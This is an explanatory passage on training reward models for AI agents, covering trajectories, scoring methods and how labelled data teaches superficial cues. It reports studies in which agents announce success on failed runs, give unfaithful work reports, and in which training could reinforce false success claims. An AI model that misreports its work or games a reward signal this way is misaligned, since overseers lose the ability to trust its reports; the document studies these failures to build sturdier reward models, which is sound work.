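# Training reward models for AI agents: trajectory data, reasoning traces and superficial cues

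## Agents, trajectories and reward models

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions in an environment such as a web browser, a desktop computer or a code repository. A reward model for agents is a separate model that takes the record of an agent's run and scores how well it went. Developers use these scores to compare agents, pick the best of several attempts and train new agents. These uses depend on the score reflecting what the agent achieved, and recent research gives reasons to doubt that it always does.

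For some tasks, a programmer can write a check that determines whether the agent succeeded, such as a set of tests that repaired code must pass. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, point out that such checks exist for only a handful of curated tasks and cannot be used on stored runs whose environment is gone. People can judge those runs, but not as many as training requires. According to *SeekJudge* (2026), the runs of computer-using agents have also grown from tens of steps to hundreds.

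### One run, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book a double room with free cancellation at the Hotel Aurora from 12 to 15 March." The agent controls a browser through a small set of commands, such as the click, type and scroll commands that *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes. A successful run might look like this.

| Step | What the agent observes | What it writes as reasoning | What it does |
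|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page of a booking site, with an empty search box | I should find the hotel first. | type "Hotel Aurora" |
| 2 | The hotel's name in a list under the box | That is the right one. | click the name |
| 3 | The hotel's page, with the dates set to tonight | The dates are wrong. | click the date field |
| 4 | A calendar for March | Arrival is on the 12th. | click "12" |
| 5 | The same calendar, with the 12th marked | Departure is on the 15th. | click "15" |
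| 6 | Two double rooms, the dearer one with free cancellation | The user wants to be able to cancel. | click "Reserve" beside the dearer room |
| 7 | A summary of the booking and a "Confirm" button | Hotel, dates and room all match. | click "Confirm" |
| 8 | A page with a booking number | The booking went through. | stop, and report: "Your room is booked from 12 to 15 March." |

The instruction and the table together form a trajectory, the ordered record of the instruction, observations, written reasoning and actions in one agent run. The third column holds the agent's thoughts, the reasoning it writes before each action. Not all researchers include thoughts in a trajectory. Sun and colleagues pair every screenshot with a thought and an action, but *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical user interfaces, defines a trajectory as screenshots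 and actions only.

If the payment card on file has expired, the click on "Confirm" instead reloads the summary page with a small red notice. The agent overlooks the notice and closes with the same message as in the successful run. The first seven steps are also identical, but the agent has not booked a room. This is a false success, a failed run that the agent reports as completed. The closing message is a superficial cue, a feature that predicts success in the training data but can change without changing whether the agent did the task.

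### The formal version

Most papers describe an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state *s* is everything true of the environment at a given moment. In the hotel example, it includes the hotel's reservation database, which the agent never sees. The observation *o* is the part that reaches the agent. For Kim and colleagues' web agents, it is a screenshot and a text outline of the elements on the page. The agent chooses an action *a*, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the environment then moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and the action. In *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the environment gives an outcome reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the run for how far the agent completed the task.

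With *u* for the instruction and *z* for the agent's thoughts, a notation close to that of Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, the trajectory is

τ = (u, o₁, z₁, a₁, o₂, z₂, a₂, …, oₙ, zₙ, aₙ)

Whether the agent succeeded depends on the hidden state, which a reward model that works from τ has to infer from observations, thoughts and actions. How well it can do this may depend on where the trajectory ends. In Xi and colleagues' notation, the trajectory ends with the last action, while *Task-Adaptive Rubrics* adds one more screenshot after it. If the hotel agent had stopped as soon as it clicked "Confirm", only that extra screenshot would distinguish the real booking from the failed one.

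### Scoring the whole run or each step

An outcome reward model scores a whole trajectory for success or failure, while a process reward model scores each step, given the instruction and the previous steps. The argument for scoring steps is that a single score at the end gives little information about a long trajectory. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes outcome supervision for web agents as sparse and delayed, and says it often rewards incorrect trajectories.

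A process reward model can still rank whole trajectories if its step scores are combined into one score. Qiu and colleagues mention the sum and the mean as the typical choices, and Xi and colleagues use the score of the final step. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also lists the minimum, which gives the whole run a low score if any single step is bad. In the hotel run with the expired card, for example, seven of the eight steps are faultless, so the mean stays high even if the model scores the last step at zero, while the minimum falls to zero.

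The term "outcome reward model" does not have one settled meaning. Lambert notes that the early outcome reward models, built for school mathematics, predicted at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the solution would end in a correct answer, and that some authors now use the term for any model trained to predict whether an answer is correct. In work on agents, it normally means a model that gives one score to a whole trajectory.

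### Three forms of output

The most common kind of reward model in language-model training returns a bare number. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single score *r*, and train it on pairs, each with a better item A and a worse item B. For agents the items can be two trajectories for the same instruction or two candidate actions at the same step. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which gives every item a positive strength *p* and sets the probability that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as p = exp(r) turns this into

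P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If A's score is 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13; if it is 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Both values depend only on the difference between the scores, so, as Lambert observes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 for a single run is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other runs, and does not by itself show whether the run succeeded.

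A different design keeps the model's ability to produce text. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) puts a question after each problem and solution, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and trains the model to continue with "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for incorrect ones. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, carry the idea over to the trajectories of coding agents and compare the two answers with each other:

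r = exp(ℓ(Yes)) / (exp(ℓ(Yes)) + exp(ℓ(No)))

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of each answer. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the remainder spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Training of this kind needs no pairs, only trajectories with a label of success or failure. The result looks like a probability of success, though nothing in the formula guarantees that three quarters of the runs with a score of 0.75 really succeed.

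The model can also write an analysis before it gives a score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as thinking and then judging: the model generates a critique, and the score depends on both the record and the critique. Often the score is again the yes/no probability, now computed after the critique. Kim and colleagues' model works through a checklist of subgoals, writes feedback and then answers "Yes", "No" or "In Progress" for each item. An item's score is the probability of "Yes" plus half the probability of "In Progress", and the step's score is the average over the items. For the hotel task, a checklist could have four items: right hotel, right dates, free cancellation and confirmed booking. After step 6, a model that assigned probability 1 to each of its answers would answer "Yes" for three items and "In Progress" for one, giving the step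 a score of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

A generative reward model is any reward model that writes text and whose score comes from that text or its token probabilities. This includes models that only answer yes or no and models that reason before answering.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is to choose among candidates. In best-of-n sampling, the agent makes *n* attempts and the system keeps the one the reward model ranks highest. With a process reward model, the system can choose during the run. In the beam search that Xi and colleagues describe, the agent proposes several actions at each point, the reward model scores them, and the search continues from only the best few.

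Developers can also use scores to filter training data for supervised fine-tuning. In this method, they show a language model example inputs with the desired outputs and adjust its parameters so that each successive token of the desired output becomes more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples, so the quality of the result depends largely on their quality. For an agent, the examples are usually successful trajectories. Pan and colleagues could sort theirs by running software tests. Where no tests exist, a reward model can do the sorting, but the next agent will then learn to imitate any failed runs that the reward model lets through.

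In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, makes its own attempts instead of copying examples. The reward model scores these attempts, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s). The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*, and Ψ is a number, derived from the reward, for how good the action turned out to be. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Over many rounds, the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not those scores are right.

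### Why agents are harder to score than answers

A competent reader can grade a solution to a mathematics problem from its text alone, but can rarely grade an agent's work that way.

An agent usually has many good ways to proceed. The hotel agent, for example, could have set the dates before it searched for the hotel. Kim and colleagues collected "wrong" actions by sampling ones that differed from a human expert's choice, but some of these were valid. An agent can type "Sony Camera" straight into a search field or click on the field first, with the same result. They filtered out such cases with rules, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

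A mistake does not always lead to failure. Xi and colleagues give the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then returns with the browser's back button. Some errors can even help, as when the data-analysis agents described by Qiu and colleagues guess a column name and learn the file's actual layout from the error message. The process reward models they tested, which were built for general reasoning, penalised such steps even in runs that reached the correct answer. The same models accepted a step in which the code ran without errors and saved a map, although the map lacked the 5.5-kilometre risk zone that the agent claimed to have drawn.

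For these reasons researchers tend to ask of a step whether it made task progress, meaning a change in the environment, or in what the agent knows, that brings the instructed goal closer. Xi and colleagues turn this into a quantity. They write Q(s, a) for the expected outcome reward after action *a* in situation *s*, and measure progress as its change from one step to the next:

progress at step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

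An agent that has to post a comment may need to leave the page and log in first. On the screen this looks like a move away from the goal, but it raises the chance of success and therefore Q. Nobody observes Q directly, and it depends on how well the agent can carry out the remaining steps.

Some actions cannot be undone. An agent can write eight solutions to an equation and discard seven, but, as Kim and colleagues point out, it cannot make eight attempts at buying a non-refundable plane ticket and keep only the best one. In such tasks, scoring the finished run comes too late to prevent a mistake, so the reward model has to compare actions before the agent takes them.

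The last difficulty, which the expired card illustrates, is that success depends on the state of the environment rather than on what the agent writes. Sun and colleagues judge success by whether the environment reached the instructed goal, whatever the agent claims. Their human annotators fail even a correct answer if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the environment. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that is asked to update a spending report and replies that it has done so. The saved report puts the user's Amazon purchases at $1,147, but the account data that the agent had retrieved earlier show $1,832.48. The error can be detected only by comparing the report with the record of the run. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues warn that a judge that relies on the agent's claims may reward convincing but false reports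 of success. *AJ-Bench* (2026) finds that judges with tools and access to the environment are substantially more accurate than judges without them, but a reward model that scores stored trajectories usually has only the record.

### Two kinds of reasoning

The phrase "reasoning trace" can refer to either the agent's thoughts or the judge's reasoning. The agent's thoughts are part of the trajectory, and a reward model may receive them as input. The judge's reasoning is the analysis that a reward model writes before its verdict, and developers can train the model to produce it. In the failed hotel run, the agent's last thought is "The booking went through." A good judge would reason that the agent has booked nothing, because the final page still shows the summary and a notice about the card, with no booking number. An experiment that drops the judge's reasoning changes what the judge learns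 to write, so its result does not establish the effect of hiding the agent's thoughts, which changes the evidence the judge receives.

The judge's reasoning used to train a reward model commonly comes from a teacher model, a stronger model that writes out its judgments. Reasoning distillation fine-tunes a smaller reward model to reproduce both the teacher's reasoning and its verdicts. The smaller model also picks up the teacher's errors, so *WebArbiter* follows distillation with reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts that match the correct answers.

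## Why labelled trajectories can teach the wrong feature

Developers train a reward model on trajectories labelled as successes or failures, adjusting it to make its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, even if it plays no part in making the task succeed. For example, the model can lower the loss by relying on the agent's statement that it made a booking, just as it can by relying on a booking number on the final page.

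### A worked calculation

Suppose the training data contain 500 successful and 500 failed runs. The agent announces success at the end of 95% of the successful runs and 50% of the failed ones.

| | Announcement | No announcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Failed runs | 250 | 250 | 500 |

A reward model that uses only the announcement accepts 725 runs and rejects 275. It classifies 475 successes and 250 failures correctly, for an accuracy of 725 / 1,000 = 72.5%. A model with no information about the runs gives each one a success probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Using the announcement lowers the average loss to 0.55, with the best probabilities being 475 / 725 = 0.66 for runs that have one and 25 / 275 = 0.09 for runs that do not.

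The result for pairs is the same. Draw one successful and one failed run at random:

- With probability 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, only the successful run has an announcement, and the model ranks the pair correctly.
- With probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, only the failed run has one, and the model ranks the pair wrongly.
- In the remaining 0.5 of cases the two runs tie, and a coin toss is right half the time.

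The accuracy is 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725. In general, if a fraction *p* of successful runs and a fraction *q* of failed runs contain the announcement, the accuracy on pairs is ½ + (p − q)/2.

Now let the model pick from five candidates, of which one succeeded. If the successful run has an announcement, it competes with the *k* failed runs that also have one, and wins with probability 1/(k + 1). For k = 0 to 4, the probabilities are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, so the average chance of winning is

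1/16 × 1 + 4/16 × 1/2 + 6/16 × 1/3 + 4/16 × 1/4 + 1/16 × 1/5 = 0.3875

This case has probability 0.95 and contributes 0.368. If the successful run has no announcement, the model can pick it only if all four failed runs lack one too, and then only one time in five, which adds 0.05 × 1/16 × 1/5 = 0.0006. In total, the model picks the successful run about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. The announcement still helps, but a model with a respectable score on pairs picks a failed run almost two times out of three.

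If failing agents come to announce success 95% of the time, the reward model's accuracy falls to 50% even though the model has not changed, because it is right about 475 successes but only 25 failures. Its accuracy in choosing among five candidates falls to 20%.

Real reward models also use the screens, but the announcement still matters if they sometimes misjudge what the screens show. Suppose the model judges the final screen correctly in 80% of both successful and failed runs, and its errors are unrelated to the announcement. A screen that looks successful then multiplies the odds of success by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A missing announcement, which occurs in 5% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones, multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. If success and failure are equally likely at the start, a run with a good final screen and no announcement has odds of 0.4, or a 29% chance of success, so a well-fitted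 model rejects it. Once failing agents announce success as often as successful ones, the same run has an 80% chance of success, but the model still gives it 29%.

More data of the same kind would not help, since a million runs with the same announcement rates would lead to the same weights. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that for reward models in general, a larger dataset reduces estimation error but not the error from misleading correlations in the data.

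The rates in the example are realistic for some agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents and found that they claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. In telecom, where the simulated user can check the state independently, the figure was 3%. Rates for individual language models ranged from 13% to 79%. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, two agent designs reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they gave a status, and two others always reported success when they finished.

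Some other agents already claim success almost as often when they fail as when they succeed, which makes the claim nearly worthless as evidence. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a strong agent on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent claimed success in 267 of its 290 successful runs (92%) and 64 of its 71 failures (90%). By the formula above, the claim alone would rank about 51% of pairs correctly. A weaker agent succeeded in 32.1% of its runs on the same tasks and in 44.9% of the runs it reported as completed, so its claims still carried some information. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based web agents ended 99–100% of their runs on altered websites by declaring the task complete, although between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed.

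### Defining a superficial cue by intervention

The booking number and the closing message both predict success, so correlation alone cannot show which features are superficial. The test is to change one feature, hold everything else fixed and see whether the outcome changes. In the successful hotel run, replacing "Your room is booked" with "I could not book the room" leaves the reservation in place, so the closing message is superficial.

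Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the corresponding condition for a predictor. Let X(z) be the input that would have appeared if the feature Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. The predictor, f, is counterfactually invariant when its output stays the same whatever value Z takes:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

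A reward model that passes this test for the closing message gives the same score to both versions of the hotel run.

For agents, the definition should cover only changes that could happen during the run. Otherwise every observation would count as superficial, since deleting the booking number from a stored screenshot does not cancel the booking. A feature is superficial if the agent could have produced a different value, with the environment working normally, without affecting whether the task was done. An agent can write "booked" without making a booking, but it cannot normally make the site issue a booking number without one. Even good evidence is unreliable when the environment is not working normally. In one test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks*, an agent submitted a product return, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order status.

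The closing message also needs care when the task is to answer a question. If the user asked for the price of a flight, changing the price in the message changes the outcome, but changing only how confidently the agent states it does not.

Trajectory length is a superficial cue only to the extent that it varies through padding. Ten idle scrolls lengthen a run without changing its outcome, but cutting off the last three steps may change the outcome too. The correlation between length and success also depends on which runs are compared. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) also found that failed runs were longer for each of 19 agents, using 9,374 trajectories on 500 tasks. But among different agents' runs on the same task, successful runs were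 longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so long runs are associated with failure when the data mix tasks of different difficulty. A reward model trained on such data could learn to prefer short runs and then choose badly between two agents' attempts at the same task.

**A report that tests passed** is a superficial cue, because the agent can write it without running anything. The test output in the observations is much better evidence, unless the agent has altered the tests, but it covers only what the tests cover. In one case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". It had pushed them to a new branch of the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update followed a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the task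 was incomplete. The same study lists 56 claims in which agents inferred a working result from an intermediate step or a restricted check.

**Careful self-checking.** A check helps to cause success when it reveals an error that the agent then repairs. Ignoring the result of a check or simply writing "I have verified everything" doesn't help, but a reward model may not distinguish these cases reliably. Advani describes a reasoning model that explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The amount of checking can also indicate which agent produced a run. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents which spent a larger share of their steps on validation solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.50 across agents), but each agent's share hardly changed with task complexity. Strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation and weak ones 12–19%. A reward model could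 use this share to recognise strong agents, but that wouldn't help it choose among several runs by the same agent. One agent solved 78% of its tasks with almost no validation, and a reward model that favoured validation would underrate it.

### When the cue is honest evidence

Although the announcement is a superficial cue, it raises the probability of success from 50% to 66%. An agent that usually reports honestly gives a reward model real information. On new runs from the same agents, a reward model that ignored the announcement would be less accurate unless it could read the outcome perfectly from the rest of the record. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes spurious features in reward models generally as partially informative about quality.

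The objection holds as long as nobody uses the scores to change the agents. Suppose a developer uses the announcement-only model to filter training data. The filter keeps 725 runs, of which 475 succeeded, so the share of successes rises from 50% to 66%, and an agent that imitates these runs may well improve. But all 725 runs end with an announcement of success, so the new agent will learn to make one after every run, including the failed ones. In the next round, the reward model will be unable to distinguish the agent's successes from its failures. Reinforcement learning can produce the same result more gradually, because a failed attempt with an announcement scores higher than one without.

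How far this goes depends on what it costs to change the feature compared with doing the task. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, analyse people who adapt to a decision rule f, such as job applicants who learn how a company filters applications. A person with features x chooses the change *a* that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where c is the cost of the change. Miller, Milli and Hardt speak of improvement if this adaptation raises the quality that the rule is supposed to measure, and of gaming if it does not. An agent in training does not weigh costs in this way, but the comparison is useful. Finishing a difficult task may take dozens of correct actions, while announcing success takes one sentence, which a policy is far more likely to produce by chance and then have reinforced.

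Miller and colleagues also show that a rule based on a superficial feature does not always lead to gaming. In their example, effort X raises quality Y, which in turn raises a visible sign Z, and the rule uses only Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people respond with more effort and their quality rises. For agents, this would require something to deter false announcements, such as a developer checking a sample of announcements against the environment and penalising the false ones. A reward model that reads only stored text provides no such deterrent.

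False reports are common enough that developers track them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now report on their models' false claims of completion. These figures do not show that reward models caused the behaviour, since an agent may also misreport because it has misread the state of the task.

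### Causal and spurious attributes

Recent papers on reward models describe the problem in causal terms. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide the attributes of an answer A to a question Q into two groups. Causal attributes C(A), such as factuality and relevance, determine its quality. Spurious attributes SP(A), such as length and formatting, correlate with people's preferences without determining quality. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes:

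R*(Q, A) = f*(Q, C(A))

Srivastava and colleagues assume that this relationship would stay the same if other people labelled the answers or another model wrote them, but that correlations with spurious attributes might change. Similarly, in the worked example, what counts as a booked room stays fixed while the share of failing agents that make the announcement rises from 50% to 95%. As a remedy, Srivastava and colleagues train on counterfactual pairs, which differ in a chosen causal attribute.

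*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal factors and requires the reward to be statistically independent of the non-causal ones. This requirement can be too strict for agents. A perfect judge of the 1,000 runs would accept 66% of the runs with an announcement and 9% of those without, so its scores would correlate with the presence of an announcement even if the announcements were removed from its input.

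Veitch and colleagues show that the right independence condition depends on how the data were generated, and warn that enforcing the wrong one may discard more information than necessary. When the label causes the features, as when an agent reports a booking because it completed one, an invariant predictor has to be independent of the feature only among cases with the same label. The perfect judge satisfies this condition because it accepts every successful run, with or without an announcement. Wang and colleagues test independence both across all responses and separately within the chosen and rejected ones.

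Someone still has to decide which attributes are spurious, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone cannot fully settle this. Length, for instance, may reflect both padding and useful detail. The decision is easier for agent tasks where a program can check the final state. A developer can change the closing message, confirm that the outcome is the same and measure how much the reward model's score changes.

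### Biases known from chat reward models

Much of the evidence that reward models learn spurious attributes comes from chat, where the model scores a single answer. Srivastava and colleagues cite 2023 work on length bias, and the problem persists in newer models, though not always in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using short and long versions of correct answers, about 171 and 477 words respectively. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised long answers and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one.

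Expressed confidence and agreement with the user had similar effects. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. On questions where the models ranked the correct answer highest without a suggestion from the user, they preferred a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length and the numbers of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold-text markers as sources of bias.

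An experiment by Yang and colleagues closely resembles the worked calculation. They placed the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a chat dataset. By the formula for pairs, the phrase alone predicts 80% of the preferences, more than the 70.6% that a standard reward model achieved when trained and tested on the original data. A standard model trained on the altered data scored 59.2% on a test set in which preferred and rejected answers carried the phrase equally often. Yang and colleagues started from a language model already trained to use the phrase, which may have made the effect larger.

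These biases can also interact. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a chat reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

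## How trajectories are collected and labelled

In the worked example with 1,000 runs, every label was correct. Real labels are sometimes wrong, and the effect depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If a random 10% of those runs are labelled wrongly, the announcement of success predicts the labels with an accuracy on pairs of 68% instead of 72.5%. If instead the labeller's only mistake is to accept one in five of the failed runs that announce success, the accuracy rises to 75.5%, although the announcement is no better as evidence of a booked room. Random errors make every feature look weaker, while errors that follow a feature make it look stronger, both in the training data and in any test set with labels from the same source.

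Labels for agent trajectories come mainly from human demonstrations, tests that run code, the success or failure of later steps, and another model's judgment.

### Human demonstrations with rejected alternatives

Kim and colleagues built the WebPRM Collection to train their process reward model for web agents. They chose 50 websites that allow automated browsing. After a three-hour training session, each annotator wrote 20 tasks for each of three or four sites: five easy, ten medium and five hard. The annotators then carried out the tasks in a tool that recorded every page and action, and wrote a short program to check each result. Kim and colleagues verified that each program marked its matching demonstration as successful, and a panel of ten people reviewed the data. Review removed 15% of the data and left 851 tasks, with a median of about five steps for easy tasks and 20 for hard ones.

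A demonstration contains only good actions, but the reward model also needs worse ones for comparison. For each step, Kim and colleagues sampled five actions from several language models, including GPT-4o mini and a small model fine-tuned on the human demonstrations. They labelled the human's action "chosen" and up to five actions that differed from it "rejected", which gave 9,473 chosen and 30,960 rejected actions. Each rejected action forms only one pair, which makes about 31,000 pairs, so the paper's headline figure of 40,000 preference pairs seems to be the sum of the chosen and rejected actions.

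The rules that filter out valid alternatives, as in the camera search, depend on what the annotator did. If the annotator clicked on an element, a click on a different element counts as wrong unless it has an equivalent effect. If the annotator scrolled, every other type of action counts as wrong. For example, if the annotator scrolls down the hotel's page to find its cancellation policy and a model instead clicks on a link to the policy at the top, the rule rejects the click even though it works just as well. For their test benchmark, which has only 776 steps, Kim and colleagues also checked the rejected actions by hand.

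The scrolling rule can also turn the type of action into a cue. At a step where the human scrolled, the rejected actions are all of other types. Kim and colleagues report that the rejected actions include a larger share of clicks and a smaller share of scrolls than the chosen ones. A reward model could therefore lower its training loss by preferring scrolls regardless of the page. Their error analysis doesn't suggest that their model did this, since one of its most frequent errors was giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the information the agent needed.

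The agent's thoughts are another difference. The annotators recorded actions without reasons, so Kim and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, write a thought for each human action. They gave it the page, the action and a screenshot of what happened next, so it wrote with hindsight. A real agent has to write its thought before the result is available. If a reward model's input includes thoughts for both chosen and rejected actions, it may learn to recognise hindsight, or just the style of the model that wrote the thoughts for the chosen actions.

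GPT-4o wrote each checklist of subgoals from the instruction and the human demonstration. Kim and colleagues kept the items broad, so applying filter A and then filter B became one item, "filtering". This makes the score depend less on the exact order of actions and reduces the harm when an agent takes a different valid route. The 851 demonstrations gave too few checklists for training, so Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write more for about 1,000 instructions from the older Mind2Web dataset and for newly invented instructions, bringing the total to 3,600. The invented instructions had no demonstrations to show what the website could do. The finished model sometimes wrote checklists that required a filter the site did not have. The added data may have contributed to this, but the researchers do not trace the cause.

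### Tests that run the code

A program can label a coding agent's runs. Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym from past changes to 11 Python projects. Each task gives the agent a report of a problem and the code as it was before a developer fixed it. The developer's tests include some that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The agent's run counts as a success if the tests pass after its own changes, called a patch, are applied. Labelling another run then takes little work, but preparing the 2,438 tasks took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time.

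Pan and colleagues trained their reward model on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed runs. Of the successes, 443 came from agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 875 from an open model they had fine-tuned. They matched the successes from each group with an equal number of failures from that group, which makes the agent's identity useless for predicting the label.

If successes and failures are balanced only in total, a reward model can still score above chance by recognising which model produced a run. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 5,700 runs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their own model, with equal numbers of successes and failures overall. Hypothetically, if Claude had produced 2,000 successes and 1,000 failures, and the other model 850 successes and 1,850 failures, the totals would balance at 2,850 each. But a reward model that recognised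 Claude's writing style could label 67.5% of the runs correctly by marking all of Claude's runs as successes and the rest as failures.

The choice of agents used to generate training runs also affects how well the reward model works on new runs. Pan and colleagues used reward models to pick from eight attempts by their fine-tuned agent. The agent solved 27% of tasks when the reward model was trained on a mix of the agent's runs and runs from GPT-4o and Claude. When the reward model was trained only on runs from GPT-4o and Claude, the result levelled off at about 22%. Training only on the fine-tuned agent's runs gave a moderate improvement.

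Jain and colleagues built R2E-Gym to get more tasks than developers' problem reports can provide. They started from small code changes in project histories, with at most 100 edited lines outside the tests. A language model wrote each problem report from the change, the tests and their output. Where a change had no tests, a model that was shown the correct fix wrote those too. This produced 8,135 tasks. Agents trained on 400 runs with generated reports and tests solved 27.8% of benchmark tasks, compared with 28.0% for agents trained on 400 runs with real ones. Generated tasks can therefore be good training material for agents, but this comparison does not measure how many labels are wrong.

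The construction guarantees that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix, but they may still pass some wrong patches and fail some correct ones. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported problem. If the tests are too narrow, a patch that repairs only the reported example can pass. A reward model trained on such labels may learn to give high scores to an agent that runs the example, sees it work and declares the problem fixed. Tests that are too strict can fail a sound patch because it differs from the developer's, and the reward model may learn to give higher scores to patches that resemble the developer's.

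Jain and colleagues studied another set of generated tests, which an agent wrote to rank candidate patches. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. On a small group of problems, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. These rates do not carry over to the tests that supplied the training labels, because the agent wrote its tests for a different purpose and without access to the correct fix. The results do indicate that a model-written test can run without errors and still be poor evidence of whether a patch is correct.

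Even perfect tests can produce misleading data, because agents succeed more often on easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A reward model that uses only the instruction to tell easy tasks from hard ones will classify 90% of runs correctly. It will also rank 90% of pairs correctly if each pair combines a random success with a random failure. But it will do no better than chance at ranking attempts at the same task, because they all share one instruction.

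Pan and colleagues tried to reduce this bias in a second reward model, for agents with a more fixed workflow, by keeping at most two successful runs per task and an equal number of failed runs. Choosing which runs to keep can introduce a new cue. When they applied the same limit to the training data for agents, they kept the successful runs with the fewest steps. If a developer chose a reward model's successful training runs that way and its failed ones at random, the selection alone would make short runs predict success.

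### More data, different mixtures

Shum and colleagues tested the effect of training data on a much larger scale. They used three language models as agents on tasks from four collections, including SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, and gathered more than 400,000 runs of up to 100 turns each. About 100,000 were usable after they discarded incomplete runs, runs with faulty tool calls, and all runs on tasks that no agent had solved, since such tasks often have unfair tests or unclear instructions.

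Shum and colleagues expect a reward model trained on a large and varied dataset to learn a general sense of correctness despite noisy labels. This is reasonable if the errors are random, but not if the tests consistently reject the same kind of valid patch.

They evaluated reward models on 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that people have checked. They used three measures:

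- The selection score is the percentage of tasks solved when the reward model picks one of the 32 attempts.
- The AUC (area under the curve) is the accuracy on random pairs of one successful and one failed run.
- The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far the scores are from actual success rates.

To calculate the last of these, Shum and colleagues sort the runs into ten bins by score and compute

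ECE = Σ (runs in bin / all runs) × |success rate in bin − average score in bin|

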